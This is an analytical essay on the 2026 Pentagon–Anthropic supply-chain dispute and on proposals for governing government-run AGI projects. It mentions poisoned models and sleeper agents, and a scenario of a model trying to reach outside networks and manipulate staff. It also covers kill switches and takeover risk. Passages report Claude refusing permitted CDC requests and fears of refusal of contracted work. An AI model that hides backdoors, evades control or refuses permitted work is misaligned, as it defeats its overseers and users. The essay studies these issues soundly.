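The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage terms permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two uses at issue.

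Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. If officers had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The talks were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

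| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
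| 4 March | Anthropic receives his letter; Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |

Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., apparently more than an hour before the deadline. Michael's email is even odder, because in his memorandum two days earlier he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Orders by social media and two laws on supply chains

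Hegseth wrote in his post that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A firm that sewed Army uniforms and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to stop using Claude or give up its Army work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

The formal designation relied on two laws that let the department exclude a risky supplier from sensitive purchases. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared hostile powers would plant malicious code or faulty parts in military systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers civilian agencies. The differences in wording between the two laws proved decisive.

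| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company first | The statute does not require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

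Neither law lets the department dictate what a supplier makes, but the department can refuse a product and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. The wider damage comes from customers' fear of the designation. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

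### Could the Defense Production Act force Anthropic to retrain Claude?

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the president make a company accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before other orders. (The priority ratings in the 2024 proposal for an AGI project rest on the same power.) Hegseth does not appear to have carried out the threat, so no court has decided how far the act reaches in a case like this. Its reach probably depends on which of three things the government demanded.

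1. **The existing model on the existing terms.** The act almost certainly covers this. Anthropic already sold Claude to the department, and the government could have demanded faster delivery or a larger share of its computing capacity.
2. **The existing model without the two limits.** This is uncertain. No engineering would be needed to lift a contractual ban. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and does not give a supplier control over what the buyer does afterwards.
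3. **A new model trained to do what Claude refuses.** This is the weakest case. Developers cannot edit a trained refusal out of a model as they would delete a line of code, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement. The regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply.

The government would have some arguments for the third demand. The act applies to anyone "capable" of doing the work, and Anthropic is capable of training models. In 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it did not normally produce, although it had already started preparing to make them. However, the act excludes employment contracts, so officials could not order individual engineers to do the training.

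Anthropic would probably add that forced retraining is compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI tried to use a different law to make it write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the request, so the courts never settled the matter.

An order to hand over Claude's weights could make this argument irrelevant. A government with the weights and a few good engineers could try to retrain the model on its own, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. But it would then have to maintain the model and judge its safety without the people who understood it best.

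### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the 2010 law and was arbitrary. She relied mainly on the government's own behaviour, including the fact that the only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote it after Hegseth had announced the designation, and said in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

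The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of a battle. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models already in use, the government argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin thought that any software supplier could do this, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also weakened the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security a few days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

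The poisoning theory has some technical basis, because the department's tests might miss hidden behaviour like that in the sleeper agent experiments. The same risk applies to every company that sells the department a model, so it is a reason to test all of their models more strictly.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The court thought one company's financial losses mattered less than judges interfering with military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US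 Supply-Risk Label*.

The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 act depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law, so both rulings can stand.

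Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers usually interpret such a phrase in light of the words before it. The majority's reading is possible on the words alone, but it is very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could reasonably fear that any of them might refuse too much.

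### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the court does not seem to have decided it by early December.

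For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. It says it has already stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling protects the company's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The rest of the government never fully broke with Anthropic. In April the White House and Anthropic discussed working together on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun using the model. Four days after the Pentagon won in Washington, Amodei signed the White House accord beside the president.

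### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The department had already chosen Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Under his January memorandum, new contracts with these companies had to allow any lawful use.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms sound like Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and relied largely on existing law, Pentagon policy and its own technical safeguards. Protections based on law and policy could weaken without a new contract if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules.

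In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not impartial, since he had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot judge the safeguards properly without the full contract and evidence of how the department uses the models.

### The case for the Pentagon

Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws that limit them, and they can vote both out. They have no such power over the chief executive of a software company, so a supplier that can forbid a lawful military use takes part in a military decision without answering to the public. The danger grows when only a few companies can build the best models, because together they could set limits that no legislature had approved.

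Another practical objection is that a commander facing an approaching swarm of drones cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Built-in refusals can also disrupt government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem.

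Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over how the military lawfully uses a product it has bought and depends on.

This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. It is a much weaker justification for a government-wide ban or a threat to every contractor. The department also weakened its case in February when, according to WFMD, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have blocked little that it wanted to do, although it could still object in principle to a supplier setting them.

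### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A developer that has tested a model knows more about its failures than a general does, and it can refuse to certify the model for a particular use without claiming authority over the military.

The argument about surveillance is that "lawful" is too weak a standard when the law is out of date. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's phone locations, purchases and posts into a profile, using data the government can legally buy. Profiling 330 million people would take 330,000 analysts a full year. No agency has that many, so the labour required protects people from surveillance that the law allows. A model that did the analysts' work would remove that protection without a vote in Congress.

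The government also still has choices when a supplier refuses. Anthropic did not ask a court to ban autonomous weapons or stop OpenAI from selling its models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the 17 former national security officials who supported a rehearing worry that companies will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

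A company's refusal can usefully restrain a government, but it is no substitute for a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because a company answers to its owners. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could give up the rest next year. Another supplier might refuse a use because it had a large customer in the country concerned.

The department and Anthropic could both have acted on their principles by ending the contract. The serious constitutional problem began when the government punished Anthropic for refusing.

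### Power over someone else's model

The dispute shows fairly clearly what the US government can do to a developer it does not own. It can stop buying from the company, keep its model out of contractors' military work and frighten its other customers. None of these measures produced a Claude without limits. The department got what it wanted from OpenAI and others instead, so Anthropic's refusal restrained the use of one model but had little effect on military use of AI in general.

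A refusal would matter more if one company had a system far ahead of the others. The government could not get an equally capable system from a rival, so it would have a much stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act or seize the model's weights. The refusal would also be more alarming, because a few executives would be denying an elected government the most powerful technology in the world.

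If the state owned the developer, officials would not need to persuade anyone outside the government to allow a use. The same department could request the use, approve it and order the staff to retrain the model. No outside supplier could insist on contract terms, publish its objections or sue. Much of what the public knows about this dispute comes from documents disclosed because of Anthropic's lawsuits.

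Employees of a state laboratory could still object, but with less legal protection. Lin refused to apply the more lenient test for government restrictions on employees' speech, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond managing a contract. That test would usually apply there. Since *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the First Amendment has not protected what public employees say as part of their official duties. A safety researcher who wrote an official memorandum against using the model in autonomous weapons could therefore lose her job for it, and would have to rely on whistleblower laws or Congress.

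## Designs for governing a government-run project

A state laboratory would have no outside supplier to object, so it would need its own rules to restrain it. Researchers have proposed several sets of rules, but no government has adopted any. The proposals differ most on who would set the system's goals, who could see inside the project, and who could stop it. Most cover stopping the project at length and the system's goals only very briefly.

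### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tentatively concludes that the West should not merge its AGI developers.

The main attraction of a merger is that Western companies would stop racing each other. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams increased the danger. But Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit could be fairly small. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Rival companies also have some reason to be careful, because they can win customers by looking safer or by finding faults in each other's models.

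The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, and pooling their chips would gain them another 6. If China responded by merging its own laboratories and gained 5 months, while bureaucracy slowed the American project by 3, the lead would shrink to 10 months. If China lacked the chips to respond and the American merger went smoothly, the lead would grow to 18 months, and the United States could spend the extra time on testing. It might not do so, because a government that had presented the project to voters as a race against China would find a pause hard to explain.

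It is clearer that a merger would concentrate power. Most people with the skills to expose the project's misconduct would work for it, so few outsiders could do so. Without competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the public might get weaker ones. The president and the project would also work closely together, which would leave fewer independent centres of power and make an AI-enabled coup easier. A law could require the project to license its models widely, but a later government could repeal it. A company in a competitive market, by contrast, has to sell to survive. Davidson and Hadshar have not seen any checks that they expect to bind a project once it is enormously powerful.

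Their answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledge that many others put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% should care much more about being able to stop, which a single project might make easier.

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more pessimistic about control but also opposes a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), MIRI's research agenda, rates the risks of four possible futures.

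| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means a bad arrangement that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship. The ratings are subjective judgements. The national project rates better than private development only on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models.

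Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war.
4. Hardware or software limits stop progress.
5. The system turns out to be misaligned.
6. Superintelligence does not provide a decisive military advantage.
7. The project's own governance fails, for example through a power grab.

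If the seven risks were independent and the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The risks are linked, since a small lead makes both haste and misalignment more likely, but the project would still have to avoid all seven.

The agenda's most useful questions are about how to change the strategy if it becomes too dangerous. Somebody has to notice the danger and have the authority to change course, and the people with that authority might lose their own power by using it. Barnett and Scher don't offer a solution, but they point out that a centralised project could become the starting point for a halt, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

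Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which the central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would then share its models with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The state would control the most expensive step, and the public would still have a choice of products. But the project would have each new model before anyone else, so someone would need to check that it wasn't secretly using the model for other purposes.

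### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out the most detailed internal rules. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, and asks how to reduce the danger if it does. She recommends seven features, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Such interviews are a good way to collect concerns and precedents, but they can't show whether a president determined to win a race would keep to the rules.

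1. **Information channels.** Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can also lodge a formal dissent, anonymously if they wish.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and so can the president.
3. **A board with legal power.** Technical experts decide whether the project may train or use each new model.
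4. **Auditors and risk monitors.** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks foreign AI projects and prepares for crises, including a threat of war, the theft of a model and a coup by people inside the project.
6. **A verification project.** Its engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty on AI.
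7. **A plan for automated research.** It limits how much authority AI systems can have over the development of their successors.

How often reports are due depends a lot on the growth factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, doubled. Anthropic's factor was four and Google DeepMind's was six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would produce six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

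The pause rule is modelled on Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. If an engineer notices, for example, that a model in training is trying to reach an outside network, she tells the designated contact, who stops the run without asking anyone else. The contact stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer sends her reasons to the auditors and risk monitors. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear about it a few hours later, and the board decides whether to resume. A spy could abuse this power to delay the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses need more senior approval.

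The design centres on the board, which would have binding powers from Congress, unlike the company committees promised in the White House accord. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, before and after the initial training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Going ahead would require a supermajority of the board.

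Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing an AI board's members the way the United States appoints those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If an AI board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, four would have to agree, so the president's party could not approve an AI model on its own. This protection would be much weaker if the president could dismiss members for how they voted. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a template, and Hanson said he was given no reason.

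The limit on automated research deals most directly with recursive self-improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made the research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project that once needed 20 reviewers would then need 600, all able to understand work that no human had done. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, but doesn't propose a number.

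She also wants to keep the geopolitics division separate from the developers, because they have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. DARPA's leaders exaggerated Japan's progress in the 1980s.

The biggest practical problem is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse admits this and concludes that her rules, which require one, would probably delay AGI. The delay seems justified if the danger is as great as she thinks, but a government that started the project to beat China would be under constant pressure to relax the rules.

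The design's seven features also leave open who writes the model specification. The board's authority covers technical safety and, as far as possible, excludes decisions about what the system is for. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her report's scope.

### A chain of command

Harris and Harris (2025), of Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, propose something much more aggressive in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, former spies, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders can't check some of the most serious claims.

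They want the project to slow down China's AI work as well as protect America's, using offensive operations from the start. They reject cooperation with Beijing until chips can enforce an agreement without either side trusting the other. Yet they also worry about American abuses of power. They think a project could build superintelligence, keep it secure and control it, and still fail because the few people in charge used it for themselves.

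Harris and Harris's model for preventing this is the command of nuclear weapons, which also has to balance speed, secrecy and democratic control. Some nuclear decisions fall to lower-level commanders, with extra checks, because there may be no time to reach the president. Harris and Harris would similarly separate decisions a small team can make on the spot from those that need someone more accountable to voters.

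Harris and Harris recognise an important limit to the comparison with nuclear command. A nuclear officer has very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to fire, and a code can confirm the order in seconds, whereas a person using an AI system can ask for anything. Checking that a 2,000-word instruction came from an authorised person is easy, but finding out whether it would help that person rig an election could take experts days. They leave open how to check instructions, how many people should approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major.

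The report's proposals for monitoring the project are better developed. Overseers would talk directly and constantly to the researchers instead of relying on managers' summaries. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. If a model became very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. Direct access to researchers is probably the best idea in the report, because it costs little and would work under almost any form of ownership. But it conflicts with the project's secrecy, since each additional overseer could leak information.

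Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy is the most plausible single department to oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. But most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI research day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a partnership in which companies build the system, and investors share the profits from any models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the system, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Such a partnership would count as a government-run project only if the department could overrule the companies.

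### Who would own the developer

Ownership became a political issue in the United States in 2026. The options range from full nationalisation, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman has supported, to the present arrangement, in which private companies work under government contracts.

Under full nationalisation, the state would own the developer, appoint its managers and keep its profits. The best argument for this is that it would make the developer accountable to voters. It would also end investor pressure to release models too early. But the same officials could decide what the system should do, use it and investigate complaints about it.

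Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own 50% of the large AI companies. If each share carried one vote, the government could block any shareholder decision but would need the vote of at least one other shareholder to pass one. It could probably prevent a change to the company's purpose, but executives would still choose the details of the model specification. Special voting rights could give the government much more control or leave it with none.

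President Trump also began to talk about government stakes in June, promising that "the public will become very rich". Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. Even half the company would have been worth only about $1,250 each. Masnick thinks companies would hand over shares mainly to avoid trouble with the president. In that case, the public might get a little money while the president gained influence that no law had given him.

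In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes both outright state ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and government shareholdings or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both would do serious damage. He argues that competing companies discover what works by trying different ideas, and that a government with shares in some of them would favour those companies and its preferred designs. He also sees a threat to free speech. He would address concerns about AI through general regulation and broad taxes instead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI coordinator, also criticises state ownership.

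Thierer's argument about discovery is strong for chatbots and medical software, where investors lose money on a bad idea. It is weaker for superintelligence, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. His worry about speech gained support recently when America.gov stopped answering questions about the 2020 election a day after its answers embarrassed the president.

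A state that owned shares in a company would also have a conflict of interest in regulating it. If a safety rule cut the company's profit by $10 billion, the government would lose $2.1 billion in revenue with corporation tax at 21%. If it also owned half the company, it would lose another $3.95 billion as a shareholder. So Thierer's taxes would create some of the same conflict, but much less of it.

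Private development under government contract, the arrangement behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, avoids most of these problems and lets either side refuse the other. But the company's executives keep the power to set the system's goals, and the public learns little about either side unless they disagree publicly.

Bostrom's paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes an improvement on this option. Companies would develop AGI under government rules, with stronger corporate governance, shareholders from around the world, and safeguards against governments seizing their property. Foreigners who stood to profit from an American system would have less reason to fear or sabotage it. The plan is also practical, because the companies and stock markets already exist. But people without savings can't buy shares, and small foreign shareholders couldn't stop the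 US government from taking the model. Much would depend on the government rules, which would have to deal with any company that tried to seize power.

### International projects

Several governments could build the system together, which would give foreigners some say over its goals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a strong reason to want this. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become the world's government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

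The most sweeping proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work, run one highly secure laboratory and share the benefits. Narrow AI, such as software for reading scans, could continue elsewhere. This would end the race, but it would give one institution all the power. Hausenloy and his co-authors did not try to show how governments could be persuaded to accept the ban. Barnett and Scher cite the proposal when they ask whether a world that had halted AI development could safely make an exception for one closely monitored project, and what would make that project democratic.

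*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) proposes copying Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The paper argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN because AGI will have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat began with a small group of members and temporary rules. An American company, Comsat, initially held 61% of the shares, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. The United States therefore had a veto but could not make important decisions alone.

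In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill bases a draft treaty on this precedent. He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but including them makes the plan much easier to judge.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Half its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

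Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. By Berg and Ho's figures, that is about 50 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Non-members that obeyed the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

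MacAskill hopes the United States would join to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. In return, the other founders would get some control over a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. They could also press the United States to join by threatening to withhold the machines and parts that American chip production needs.

### Votes and inspections

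MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions, which include limits on the model specification, need two-thirds of the votes. His summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition, so under its terms the United States could pass a major decision with the support of any members holding about another 15% of the votes.

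The treaty allocates 52% of the shares to the United States, 15% to the other founders and 10% to countries that obey the rules, and offers the remaining 23% for sale. Shares carry votes unless companies own them. If the 52% is a share of all the equity and only voting shares count towards the total, the American share of the vote depends on who buys the 23%.

| Which shares carry votes | Voting shares | US share of the vote |
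|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the 23% | 100% | 52% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 77% | 67.5% |
| As above, and the 10% carries no votes either | 67% | 77.6% |

In the second and third cases, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds of the votes and could set the limits on the specification without allies. The condition that six founders must agree would prevent this, as would a fixed cap on any one country's votes, which Intelsat adopted in its permanent rules.

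The founders' votes matter only if the United States still respects them once the system works. MacAskill therefore wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can use. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would make it harder for the United States to seize a stored model, but it would do less to protect a running one, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. The kill switches might also allow one nervous or corrupt government to shut down a system that the others had come to depend on.

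Every international design also needs a way to detect cheating. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps reveal weapons work because a bomb needs much more enrichment than reactor fuel. Inspectors at a data centre, however, would find no physical trace of what its chips had calculated. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants research on controls inside the chips. One type of chip would need a licence to keep working, and another would block its own connection to a large cluster. She cites an estimate that flexible versions could be prototyped after about 18 months of concerted work, but replacing the millions of chips already in use would take much longer.

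Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested instruments for measuring underground nuclear explosions, while still aiming missiles at each other. But inspectors could learn from chip controls only how much training a country had done. They would have to examine the model itself to find out whose interests it served.

### One request under three designs

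Suppose a White House official wants to add a sentence to the system's specification: "Where American interests conflict with those of other countries, favour American interests." If the official succeeds and Kenya's health ministry later asks the system which malaria vaccine to buy, the system might recommend an American one without mentioning that an Indian one is cheaper and just as good.

| | Who must agree | Who would know | Who could refuse |
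|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | Probably the project's leaders | Leaders, technical staff and probably the auditors and board | Leaders; the board, but only on safety grounds |
| Harris and Harris's partnership | Project leaders, and perhaps others if the change counts as "major" | Leaders, the researchers who make the change and the oversight team | Anyone whose approval the rules require; perhaps the company |
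| MacAskill's international body | Governments with two-thirds of the votes, including six founders | Representatives of the member governments | The United States, or any four founders |

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the board would see the retrained model when the developers asked to use it. A member who thought the sentence unfair to Kenyans would have no authority to vote against it for that reason, but might have a technical objection. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training the American system to mislead foreign health ministries might similarly make it less honest with its own operators, a safety problem the board could act on. An engineer could raise the same point through the dissent channel. If the sentence caused no wider dishonesty, the board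 would probably have to approve it.

Harris and Harris want the system to serve the American people, so the official could say that the sentence only spells out the project's purpose. Their safeguards would be more useful against a sentence that favoured the president's party, because researchers would have a duty to report it and overseers would hear about it directly. The company might also refuse either request if its contract allowed it to, but the Pentagon has already shown how it treats a supplier that refuses.

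MacAskill's body is the only one of the three with a clear rule on goals. The draft treaty gives an example of the limits on the specification: the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. The United States would need at least five other founders to help remove that limit, and they would have little reason to, since the official's sentence would work against them too. But the official could propose "Favour the interests of member countries" as a compromise. Every founder would gain from that sentence, and Kenya would have no vote if it had not joined.

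The official might also bypass the formal procedure by phoning a manager at the company that trains the model and asking for changes to the training data. The specification the governments had approved would stay the same. The other founders would find out only if their own experts could examine the data and the weights, and MacAskill's draft does not guarantee them that access.
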